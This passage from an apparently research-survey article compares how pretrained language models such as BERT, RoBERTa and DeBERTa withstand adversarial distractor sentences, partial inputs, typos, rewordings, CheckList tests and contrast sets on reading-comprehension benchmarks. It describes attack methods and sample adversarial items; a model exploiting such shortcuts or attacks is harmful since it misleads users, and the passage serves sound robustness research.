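Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, found a much steeper fall. The base version of BERT scored 82.7 F1 on ordinary questions and 48.8 on items with a changed meaning. This 34-point loss was close to those of two early systems, a version of the Mnemonic Reader (35 points) and R-Net (37 points).

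They built their test from three kinds of item:

- 9,981 ordinary SQuAD questions.
- 8,032 meaning-changing items, sampled from AddSent and from the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0.
- 5,590 meaning-preserving items, in which a program had replaced words in the question or the answer's sentence with synonyms.

The meaning-changing items test for overstability and the meaning-preserving ones for oversensitivity.

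Zhou, Huang and Zhu calculated the meaning-changing score only on items that have an answer, because many of the models had learned to choose "unanswerable" as a strategy. The remaining items should be mostly AddSent material, without the unaltered questions that seem to have raised the scores in Bowman's table. The researchers also trained the models on only about half of SQuAD, which helps explain why BERT scored 4.5 points lower on ordinary questions than in the experiment by Zhou, Nie and colleagues.

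After allowing for both differences, the two results for BERT-base are close. The earlier calculation gave an estimate of 53 or 54 F1 on altered passages. Subtracting the 4.5 points that BERT also lost on ordinary questions gives an expected score of about 49. The figures of 63.7 and 48.8 may therefore reflect nearly the same robustness, despite the gap between them.

BERT-base led the Mnemonic Reader by 6 points on ordinary questions and by 7 on the meaning-changing ones, so apart from being better overall, it was hardly more resistant to being misled. Aspillaga and colleagues saw a clearer difference, but they used BERT-large and compared it with the weaker Match-LSTM. The apparent progress depends on both the size of the pretrained model and the early system it is compared with.

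### Training on one weakness can worsen the other

Zhou, Huang and Zhu also trained each model on only one kind of altered item and tested it on both kinds. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training items | BERT, changed meaning | BERT, same meaning | Mnemonic Reader, changed meaning | Mnemonic Reader, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 73.1 | 41.9 | 67.0 |
| Meaning-changing only | 77.8 | 26.4 | 69.9 | 52.0 |
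| Meaning-preserving only | 48.8 | 79.9 | 35.5 | 69.1 |
| Ordinary and both altered kinds | 84.1 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.6 |

BERT's score on reworded questions fell from 73.1 to 26.4 after it was trained on meaning-changing items. It had become more likely to reject a sentence that didn't match the question, and apparently could no longer distinguish a synonym from a real difference in meaning. The training items included unanswerable questions, so BERT may also have learned to answer "unanswerable" whenever the wording differed.

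Zhou, Huang and Zhu concluded that fixing one weakness makes the other worse. This was true in both directions for the Mnemonic Reader but in only one for BERT, whose score on meaning-changing items was unchanged at 48.8 after training on synonyms. Training on meaning-changing items, however, lowered BERT's score on reworded questions by 47 points, compared with 15 for the Mnemonic Reader.

When trained on ordinary, reworded and meaning-changing items together, BERT improved on both altered sets and lost about 4 points on ordinary questions, whereas the Mnemonic Reader got worse on the reworded items. But BERT then scored higher on meaning-changing items (84.1) than on ordinary questions (79.0). A misleading sentence shouldn't make a passage easier to read, so BERT had probably learned to recognise how these items were made. Jia and Liang had seen the same thing when they retrained BiDAF.

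Yang, Cui and colleagues tried training BERT without misleading sentences. During fine-tuning, they shifted its word vectors slightly in whichever direction increased its error most and trained it to answer correctly anyway, a method developed for images. Together with a variant that also used unlabelled questions, this raised BERT-large from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent and from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary questions. They attributed most of the gain on AddSent to better reading in general. The training gave little protection against misleading sentences because a fluent sentence about the wrong company is a different problem from a small shift in a word's vector.

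### Do the wrong answers still come from the added sentence?

In 2017, 96.6% of the four main systems' wrong answers on AddSent came from the added sentence. Aspillaga and colleagues looked through the transformers' failures by hand and presented one as representative, but they didn't count how many followed the pattern.

The question in that case was "What company took over Edison Machine works?", and the correct answer was General Electric. The added sentence, "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well," shares the words "took over" with the question but describes the takeover of a different company. All three transformers answered "Stark Industries". XLNet gave this answer a probability of 43.3%, BERT 75.5% and RoBERTa 99.9%, even though RoBERTa had the best exact match on ordinary questions.

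They also examined the attention heads, the separate sets of comparisons that a transformer makes within each layer. They found attention to the wrong answer in 60% of RoBERTa's heads, 52% of XLNet's and 30% of BERT's. This doesn't explain the error by itself, because BERT had the lowest share of such heads but was more confident than XLNet.

There is better evidence in the remedy that Zhou, Huang and Zhu proposed. Their method takes a model's probabilities for the possible answers and adjusts each one according to the sentence that contains it:

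$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; e^{\,C \sum_l \lambda_l f_l(x,\,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's original probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $Z$ rescales the results so they sum to one. Each $f_l$ compares one aspect of the question (names and dates, synonyms and antonyms, or verbs) with the sentence around the answer. It should be positive when the two agree and negative when they conflict. The weights $\lambda_l$ set how much each comparison counts, and $C$ sets the strength of the whole adjustment.

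If the question is about the largest city in America in the 1780s and one sentence names New York as the largest "since 1790s", the method lowers the probability of "New York" because the dates conflict. It finds such conflicts with WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday concepts.

When BERT was trained only on meaning-preserving items, this method raised its F1 on meaning-changing items from 48.8 to 77.2. It works mainly by moving probability away from answers in sentences that conflict with the question. The 28-point gain suggests that many of BERT's wrong answers came from such sentences, which are the kind AddSent is designed to add. It also suggests that BERT often had the correct answer among its likely candidates but failed to check the names and dates.

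This evidence is still indirect, because other sentences in a passage can also conflict with the question, and the method also influences the model during training. But the example and the effect of the remedy both fit the error that Jia and Liang described, in which a system selects a sentence that resembles the question over one that answers it.

### How later models did

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 transformers with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The best F1 any of them achieved was 84.1 on the AddSent challenge set and 85.0 on the AddOneSent challenge set. The corresponding scores on ordinary SQuAD questions were 9.7 and 8.8 points higher.

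These scores exclude the unaltered questions, so they are stricter than a plain average over the released files. But they don't seem to be based on the worst added sentence for each question, because then the AddSent score should be well below the AddOneSent score, and the two are less than a point apart. The 84.1 therefore can't be compared directly with BERT-large's 61.0.

AddOneSent allows a fairer comparison because no question has more than one added sentence. The next table estimates F1 on just the questions that received one. The estimates for the older systems and for people assume that they did as well on the unaltered questions as on ordinary ones. The row for BERT-large also assumes that Yang, Cui and colleagues used the 2017 scoring. The estimates could easily be wrong by a few points.

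| | Ordinary questions | Questions with a random added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81 | 41 |
| BERT (base) | 87 | 53 |
| XLNet (base) | 89 | 62 |
| BERT (large) | 91 | 66 |
| Best model of Gupta and colleagues | 94 | 85 |
| Humans | 93 | 88 |

The first pretrained transformers closed about a quarter to a half of the gap between ReasoNet's score and the human score, and the best later model closed most of it. That model still lost about 9 points when a misleading sentence was present, roughly twice as many as people did. It was also chosen from 19 models because it scored highest on this test, so a typical model from the group would do worse.

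In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the competition between the true sentence and the false one by training models to judge whether a single sentence answers a question. They then tested the models on the last sentences of Jia and Liang's passages, where the misleading sentences are. A model should reject a misleading sentence. Even so, the accuracy of T5-Large, a transformer with 737 million parameters, fell from 94.4% on ordinary question-sentence pairs to 79.7% on these, and the other models' accuracy fell further.

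All 19 models were fine-tuned on the task, as BERT and XLNet were. Gupta and colleagues also tried Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, with a few worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. They left it out of the comparison because it scored below their cutoff of 85 F1 on ordinary reading-comprehension questions. Their best score is therefore the best among fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters. It may not hold for the far larger general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026, which people mostly use through prompts.

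## Do pretrained models still answer without reading the question or the passage?

AddSent adds a misleading sentence to a passage. A *partial-input test* instead removes all or most of the question or the passage. If the system still answers correctly, it didn't need the missing part. Several early systems did surprisingly well on such tests. BERT and its successors do too, mostly on multiple-choice questions, but this doesn't show that they ignore the question or the passage when they have both in full.

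### Early systems without a question or a passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested early systems on corrupted versions of five datasets. To make the questions useless, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. To make the passages useless, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among those words. The table gives some of their results, as F1 for SQuAD and as accuracy for the other datasets.

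| Dataset | System | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | Gated-Attention Reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-Attention Reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Key-Value Memory Network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

In Who-did-What, the system must fill in a person's name missing from one news article, using a second article about the same events. There are 3.5 candidates on average, so guessing would be right roughly 30% of the time. The system reached 52.2% without seeing the sentence it had to complete. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that it had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset replaces names with codes to prevent this, and scores fell much further there.

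In the Children's Book Test, the "question" is a sentence with a word missing, and the passage is the 20 sentences before it. When the missing word was a verb, the system did slightly better without the passage.

SQuAD came out best, and Kaushik and Lipton called it unusually carefully designed. But their tests could detect only shortcuts visible in the question alone or the passage alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed how much such tests can miss. Feng and colleagues took a natural language inference dataset, made three copies of every item, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with its label. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't beat guessing on this dataset, but a model that also sees the premise can get every item right by copying the label, without understanding the hypothesis.

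A less extreme shortcut on SQuAD is to look for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) found that this sentence contains the answer to 76.3% of SQuAD questions. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the remaining ones. Deleting all the other sentences in the passage raised its score on the first group slightly, to 82.8. On Jia and Liang's AddSent passages, the same deletion raised its score from 58.2 to 81.1, apparently because it usually removed the misleading sentence.

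### Questions cut to one or two words

Sugawara and colleagues also gave BiDAF only the first few words of each question. One SQuAD question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", and the passage contains just one date, November 2014. BiDAF returned that date from the word "When" alone. But few SQuAD questions are this easy. BiDAF's F1 fell from 77.2 with the full question to 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one.

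Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, chose which words to delete by their effect on the system. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ in question $x$ as the drop in the system's confidence in its answer $y$ when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $f$ is the probability the system assigns to the answer, and $x_{-i}$ is the question without the word. They repeatedly deleted words of low importance, as long as the system kept exactly the same answer. To save time, they estimated importance from the network's gradients, and they tried several deletion orders to find the shortest question that kept the answer.

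Feng and colleagues shortened SQuAD questions from an average of about 12 words to 2.3 without changing the answers of DrQA, an early system. DrQA answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only "did" was left. People's F1 fell from 80.6 on the full questions to 31.7 on the shortened ones.

The deletion procedure guarantees that the answer stays the same, so the results that matter are how short the questions become and how confident the system remains. Feng and colleagues attributed the overconfidence to inputs unlike anything in the training data. DrQA had never seen a one-word question in training, so it had no reason to learn to be unsure about one. When they trained it to be uncertain about shortened questions, the shortest questions that kept the answer grew to an average of 5.0 words,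 while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same.

In one case, the first deletion made the question unanswerable. The passage reports where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the least important word for DrQA was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but DrQA gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Its answer apparently depended little on the one word that distinguishes the two teams, which is also the kind of word that AddSent changes.

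### The same cuts on BERT

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, ran similar tests on BERT-large. They fine-tuned it on intact questions and passages, then removed or shuffled words in the test items. In one test, they kept only question words such as "when" or "how", which is close to the earlier test with the first word alone, so we can compare the two generations of models. The table includes RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese schools. Each question has four answer options, so guessing gives 25%.

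| System and dataset | Full question | First word or question words only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, SQuAD (F1) | 77.2 | 14.9 |
| BERT-large, SQuAD (F1) | 91.5 | 15.2 |
| Gated-Attention Reader, RACE (accuracy) | 42.7 | 36.4 |
| BERT-large, RACE (accuracy) | 68.8 | 56.7 |

Both the early system and BERT rely on the question much more on SQuAD than on RACE. Without the question on RACE, the early system kept 64% of its advantage over guessing, and BERT kept 72%. In this comparison, the early result also holds for BERT, and how much a system relies on the question depends more on the dataset than on the system.

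However, a model that does well on RACE without the question may still be reading the passage properly. If the passage supports only one of the four options, a careful reader can choose it without seeing the question.

The other changes affected the passage:

| Change to the passage | SQuAD (F1) | RACE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 68.8 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 66.8 |
| Function words such as "the" and "of" removed | 80.7 | 62.0 |
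| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| Only the sentence most similar to the question | 68.5 | 52.1 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 51.7 |
| Passage removed | not tested | 41.0 |

Word order affects BERT's performance on SQuAD, but the model keeps two thirds of its score when the words in each sentence are scrambled. In another test, Sugawara and colleagues replaced each word with a code for its part of speech and a number, so "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" became "noun27 noun28 noun29". BERT still scored 61.2 on SQuAD after training on this text. The codes removed the words' meanings, so BERT must have relied on patterns such as which codes appeared in both the question and the passage.

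Sugawara and colleagues then took only 20 questions from each dataset that BERT had originally answered correctly and checked whether people could solve the altered versions. When all the words of a RACE passage were shuffled, people could find a good reason for the answer in 30% of cases, while BERT was right in 75%. They conjectured that BERT used patterns in the options that people don't notice.

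They presented these results as evidence about the datasets. If one model can answer a question after the word order is removed, the question doesn't require it. But a model's failure doesn't show that the question requires word order, because another model might still succeed.

### Multiple-choice answers without the passage

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead trained BERT-large on data with the questions, the passages or both removed, then tested it on complete items. The table gives accuracy on three of their tests. MCScript is about everyday activities and has two options per question, while DREAM is about dialogues and has three.

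| Training data | RACE (high school) | MCScript | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.7 | 87.7 | 62.8 |
| Without questions | 57.8 | 84.5 | 62.2 |
| Without passages | 51.5 | 76.8 | 41.9 |
| Options only | 45.3 | 72.5 | 41.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

On DREAM, training without questions lowered BERT's score by less than one point. On MCScript, BERT reached 72.5% after training on the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option gives only 55.0% on MCScript, so length alone doesn't explain BERT's score. The test items were complete, so these scores measure how much BERT can learn from incomplete training examples, which is not quite the same as how well it answers when the passage is missing.

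In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, on RACE and tested it on items with parts removed. The items were new four-option questions that trained crowdworkers had written about passages from seven sources. For half of the questions, the workers also had to fool another model, UnifiedQA. The table covers the questions on which people agreed most.

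| Input | Ordinary questions | Questions written to fool a model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Without the question | 74.6 | 54.0 |
| Without the passage | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Options only | 34.7 | 30.6 |

DeBERTa was far more accurate than BERT had been on RACE, but when it saw only the answer options from Sugawara and colleagues' questions, it scored just 6 to 10 points above chance. Training on partial inputs didn't help much either. Sugawara and colleagues concluded that their questions had no severe artifacts (patterns that accidentally give away the answer). The crowdworkers who wrote the questions had passed a test in writing ones that require the whole passage and have plausible wrong options. Careful question writing can evidently limit this problem even for a strong pretrained model.

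### AdvRACE: four tests on four pretrained models

Partial-input tests don't show how a model reacts when a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, built a benchmark called AdvRACE to test this. It contains four altered versions of the 4,934 RACE test questions:

- **Misleading sentences.** A program builds them much as AddSent does, but it uses the wrong options as fake answers and inserts two sentences at random places in the passage.
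- **Misspelled keywords.** The program swaps neighbouring letters in important words.
- **Extracted options.** A model trained to find likely answers picks phrases from the passage, and these replace the wrong options.
- **Generated options.** A model writes new wrong options based on the passage and the question.

Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another descendant of BERT, on ordinary RACE questions. The table gives their accuracy.

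| Test | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RACE | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 |
| Misleading sentences | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 |
| Misspelled keywords | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| Extracted options | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| Generated options | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Average relative loss | 40.3% | 29.2% | 25.4% | 22.9% |

On average, models with higher original scores lost a smaller share of those scores. Most of this difference comes from the misleading sentences, which lowered BERT's score to chance level but ALBERT's by only 17 points. With extracted options, all four models lost 34 to 36 points, so ALBERT's relative loss was smaller mainly because it started higher. With generated options, BERT lost the fewest points. The newer models had therefore become much better at handling misleading sentences, but not at rejecting wrong options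 that quote the passage.

People answered at least 89.8% of the questions correctly in each altered version, based on samples of 50. But some of the extracted options are arguably correct. In one passage, a boy comes home crying with "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. When asked why he was in tears, a model chose "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test", while the official answer was "he failed in the Chinese exam". Such cases may slightly inflate the losses.

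### A shortcut in the data or in the model

A good partial-input score can support the claim that a dataset permits a shortcut, or the claim that a particular model uses that shortcut when it has the full input. Researchers have not always distinguished these claims. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for natural language inference, takes above-chance scores as a sign that models learn to exploit patterns in the data. But a model with the full input has an alternative to the shortcut, which the model in a partial-input test lacks.

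For AdvRACE, Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions whose wrong options were extracted from the passage, but showed it only the options. It chose correctly 73.8% of the time, presumably because phrases cut from a passage look different from answers written by an examiner. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary RACE apparently didn't use this shortcut, since it scored only 48.8% on the same test, even with the question and passage, and should have done far better otherwise. It had no chance to learn the shortcut because examiners also write the wrong options in ordinary RACE.

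On ordinary RACE, RoBERTa scored 39.8% when given only the answer options, about 15 points above guessing. The data therefore contain a modest shortcut, but we can't tell from this result how many of the model's correct answers depend on it when the model gets the full input, where it scored 83.7%.

We can test whether a model uses the passage by changing the passage so that a different option becomes correct, while keeping the options the same. One MCScript question asks when someone woke up and offers "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". Suppose a model trained only on the options picks seven o'clock because people in such stories tend to get up early. If we change the time in the passage from 7:00 to 9:00 and the full model, which also sees the passage and question, switches its answer, it has used the passage. If it still picks seven o'clock, it has probably relied on the options or on a general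 expectation.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) builds on Srikanth and Rudinger's (2022) proposal to use such altered inputs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a related method to models that judge what went wrong in a recorded run of an AI agent. It moves one cue in the record and leaves the actual error in place, so any change in the model's verdict must come from moving the cue.

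There is some direct evidence that BERT used a shortcut when given the full input. In 2019, Si and colleagues shuffled the words of the question and the wrong options together and appended them to the passage. For the question about waking up, this added "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" The string is meaningless, so it shouldn't affect the answer. But BERT's accuracy on high-school RACE questions fell from 64.7% to 34.5%, and across all their datasets it lost about half its score on average. It had apparently favoured options whose words occurred in the passage, though strings this odd may also disrupt a model for other reasons.

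In a second case, training RoBERTa on AdvRACE's misleading sentences raised its accuracy on that test from 62.3% to 88.0%. Si and colleagues then inserted the question together with the *correct* option, which should make the task easier. The retrained model scored 19.7%, worse than guessing, while the original model scored 95.8%. The retrained model had learned to reject whichever option an inserted sentence repeated. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF had learned a similar rule, and pretraining didn't prevent this in RoBERTa.

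### When the model already knows the answer

A model can also answer without the passage because it learned the fact during pretraining. One SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858. Someone who knows the story can answer "Bernadette Soubirous" without the passage, and a language model might too. In that case the question has no artifact, and the correct answer doesn't show that the model would ignore a passage if given one.

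Answering from memory was a minor concern for early systems, which had little knowledge beyond their training examples and ready-made word vectors. The concern was also limited for BERT on SQuAD, because BERT has to select its answer from the passage. General-purpose language models of 2025 and 2026 can write the answer directly and were trained on far more text. For them, a high score without the passage could come from a shortcut in the dataset, knowledge of the subject, or having seen the test item in training.

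DeBERTa's results give a rough check on how much factual knowledge contributed. If it mattered greatly, questions about Wikipedia articles should be much easier to answer without the passage than questions about invented stories. Without the passage, DeBERTa scored 41.1% on Wikipedia science articles and 40.7% on children's stories written by crowdworkers. It scored 46.9% on Wikipedia articles about the arts and related subjects, but it also did somewhat better on those with the options alone. Recall of specific facts therefore seems to explain little of DeBERTa's score, though general knowledge of the world could still help with both kinds of text. A much larger model might give a different result.

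Pretraining can also help for reasons other than factual knowledge. In SWAG, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The test includes options from a language model trained on a collection of books that was also in BERT's pretraining text. BERT scored 74.9% on SWAG without the first sentence and 85.4% with it. Sugawara and colleagues suspected that the shared text gave BERT an unfair advantage.

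They suggested testing models on fictional texts, where real-world knowledge can't supply the answer. Changing a fact in a real passage serves the same purpose. If the passage about Lourdes named a different person, a model that followed the text would give the new name, while a model that relied on memory would still answer "Bernadette Soubirous".

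## Do misspellings, rewordings and simple skill tests still expose failures?

A reading system is oversensitive if it changes its answer because of a typo or rewording that would not confuse a person. This is the opposite of the weakness that AddSent exposes. The first pretrained transformers still failed badly when every word was misspelled, but later ones handle realistic typos and ordinary rewordings fairly well. Short tests of basic skills were much harder for BERT, and far larger models still make errors with one of those skills, handling negation.

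### Passages with every word misspelled

Aspillaga and colleagues took five kinds of noise from Belinkov and Bisk's work on translation and applied each to the SQuAD passages, altering every word but leaving the questions unchanged. They also changed the reference answers to match the altered text, so a model could still get full marks by selecting the right words.

The mildest kind of misspelling consisted of real typing errors collected from the edit histories of websites. The other four kinds were artificial. For example, swapping two neighbouring letters turned "expression" into "exrpession", and replacing one letter with another beside it on the keyboard turned it into "exprwssion". The table gives exact-match scores.

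| Noise in the passage | Match-LSTM | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Real typing errors | 19.7 | 47.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 17.8 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| One letter replaced by a nearby key | 9.4 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 30.4 |
| All but first and last letters shuffled | 20.2 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| All letters shuffled | 4.1 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

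The transformers scored higher than Match-LSTM in every row except the last, where all four models failed. Whether they were more robust depends on whether we measure the loss as a share of the score or in points. With swapped letters, BERT lost a smaller share than Match-LSTM (59% against 71%) but more points (49 against 43), because it started higher. The result for real typing errors is clearer, since all three transformers lost fewer points (BERT 35, RoBERTa 31 and XLNet 28) than Match-LSTM (41).

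The noise requires a model to recognise garbled words in the passage and match them to the correctly spelled words in the question. A system that mostly looks for the question's words in the passage will find few of them, so part of the drop in performance may come from this word-matching shortcut rather than from poor spelling recognition.

The way transformers divide up text may also matter. BERT keeps a common word whole and splits an unfamiliar one into pieces from a fixed list, so it can process any misspelling, whereas a system that looks up whole words has no entry for "exrpession". But the pieces of a misspelled word may have little to do with the word's meaning, because the network learned their vectors from other words.

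Aspillaga and colleagues suggested that this is why a single swap did almost as much damage as shuffling most of the word. BERT's scores fit the idea, since shuffling lowered them by only five points more than a swap did. RoBERTa's fit less well, since the difference was 14 points. Another possible reason is that a swap can alter short words like "the" and "of", while shuffling the middle letters can't change a word of three letters or fewer. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

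Swapping two letters harmed the transformers' performance less than replacing one. Perhaps a word with swapped letters is split into pieces closer to those of the original, or perhaps swaps are more common in the pretraining text. Familiarity would also explain why real typing errors were the easiest kind. The transformers scored 9 to 14 points higher on them than on swapped letters, while Match-LSTM, which had no such pretraining, scored only two points higher.

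Aspillaga and colleagues warned that these tests are much harsher than real text, in which only a few words are misspelled. The scores measure how models cope with extreme noise, and models should do considerably better on an ordinary document with some typos.

### Typos at a more realistic rate

A single typo can still change a model's answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, swapped two neighbouring letters in SQuAD questions and found that BERT-large changed its answer in 11.6% of cases. In a question about the ideal duty of a Newcomen engine, an early steam engine, misspelling "duty" as "udty" changed BERT's answer from "7 million" to "5 million".

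Aspillaga and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and two earlier recurrent networks on natural language inference, misspelling one word in each hypothesis. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 79.5% and RoBERTa's from 90.0% to 85.3%. The accuracy of one recurrent network, the winner of a 2017 competition, fell from 74.2% to 51.1%, but the other's fell only from 70.2% to 65.0%, a smaller drop than BERT's. As with added sentences, the transformers' apparent progress depends on which early system we compare them with.

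Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, tested nine fine-tuned models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters. They collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and used them to introduce errors into roughly a tenth of the words. The models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average across six languages and three tasks.

These averages include sorting users' requests by purpose, a task on which typos lowered scores by less than a point. In English natural language inference, the multilingual version of BERT fell from 82.6% to 71.9%, while mT5, the largest model in the study, fell from 91.3% to 86.0%. Some of these losses may be legitimate, because the method collected pairs of words that differ by one letter, and both words can be valid, as when German "hören" (to hear) becomes "hörten" (heard). The study didn't include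 reading comprehension, so we can't convert its figures into SQuAD scores.

### Reworded questions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) searched for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but change a system's answer. Gan and Ng (2019) later built two sets of reworded SQuAD questions, one ordinary and one intended to mislead.

On the synonym test by Zhou, Huang and Zhu, BERT-base and the older Mnemonic Reader each lost about ten points of F1, so this failure persisted in BERT-base and was nearly as large as before.

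Later models did better. Gupta and colleagues tested their 19 fine-tuned transformers on Gan and Ng's questions. The best F1 on the ordinary rewordings was 92.6, only 1.4 points below that model's score on standard SQuAD questions. On the misleading rewordings, the best F1 was 85.9, a drop of 8.1 points.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on a related task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Both models were about 91% accurate on ordinary pairs. But when one question was a simple rewording of the other, such as the same question with "Do you think" in front, BERT missed the match in 69% of cases and RoBERTa in 25%.

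RoBERTa did no better when questions switched between active and passive voice. It should have accepted "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as the same question, but it failed on 98.6% of such pairs. It should have treated "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as different questions, but it failed on all such pairs. Both results are worse than guessing. RoBERTa seems to have compared the order of the names, which differs in the first pair and is the same in the second.

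### CheckList: tests of one skill at a time

These Quora tests are part of CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues based on software testing. Programmers test the small functions of a program separately, without looking at the code inside. In the same way, a CheckList user lists the skills that a task requires, such as understanding negation, pronouns or the order of events, and writes tests for each. There are three types of test:

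- A *minimum functionality test* is a collection of very simple items with known answers.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should leave the answer the same, such as a typo.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Users can create many test items at once by writing a template, such as "P1 is not a PROFESSION, P2 is", and having a program fill in names and jobs. The *failure rate* is the share of these items on which the model gives the wrong answer or changes its answer when it shouldn't.

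One reading-comprehension item has the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?" The answer is Aaron, but BERT-large answered Mark. It failed on every item of this type, although its F1 on SQuAD was 93.2. Random guessing between the two names would be right half the time. BERT apparently selected the name next to "an actor" and ignored the word "not".

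| Skill | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Victoria is younger than Dylan. Who is less young? | 20.0% |
| Subject and object | Richard bothers Elizabeth. Who is bothered? | 60.8% |
| Opposites | Jacob is shorter than Kimberly. Who is taller? | 67.3% |
| Negation in the passage | Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is. Who is a writer? | 67.5% |
| Order of events | Logan became a farmer before Danielle did. Who became a farmer last? | 82.9% |
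| Negation in the question | Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor? | 100.0% |
| "Former" and "latter" | Kimberly and Jennifer are friends. The former is a teacher. Who is a teacher? | 100.0% |

The rates depend partly on the words that fill the template. When the text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, BERT wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it failed only 3.2% of the time, apparently because it relied on an association between doctors and men. Secretaries showed the opposite pattern, so an average such as 67.5% can combine near-perfect results for some names with near-total failure for others.

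Ordinary test sets can hide such weaknesses. In a sentiment task, BERT-base correctly classified 91.5% of the test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." RoBERTa failed on only 7.2% of them, so pretrained transformers did not all do badly on this test.

CheckList doesn't show whether BERT improved on the early systems, because Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test them. Its short invented passages also differ greatly from the Wikipedia paragraphs used to fine-tune BERT. The unfamiliar style could explain part of the failure, but not why BERT so consistently chose the wrong name.

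### Contrast sets: small edits that change the answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) stayed closer to real test data. Researchers who knew a dataset well took items from its test portion and edited them slightly, usually so that the correct answer changed. The original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. A shortcut that happens to get the original right should often fail after the edit, because most of the words stay the same.

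One item comes from Quoref, a dataset for testing whether models can work out whom a pronoun or description refers to. In the passage, the secret agent Matt Helm has to stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who is armed with spy gadgets, and the answer is Helm. The edited passage reads "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", so the answer to the same question is now Tung-Tze. A model that links "spy gadgets" with "secret agent" would still answer Helm.

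Gardner and colleagues avoided consulting a model's answers while writing the edits, whereas AddSent selects edits that fool a particular model. They didn't want a test that reflected one model's quirks. The next table gives their results for four reading-comprehension datasets. *Consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers the original and every edited version correctly.

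| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | MTMSN, built on BERT | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
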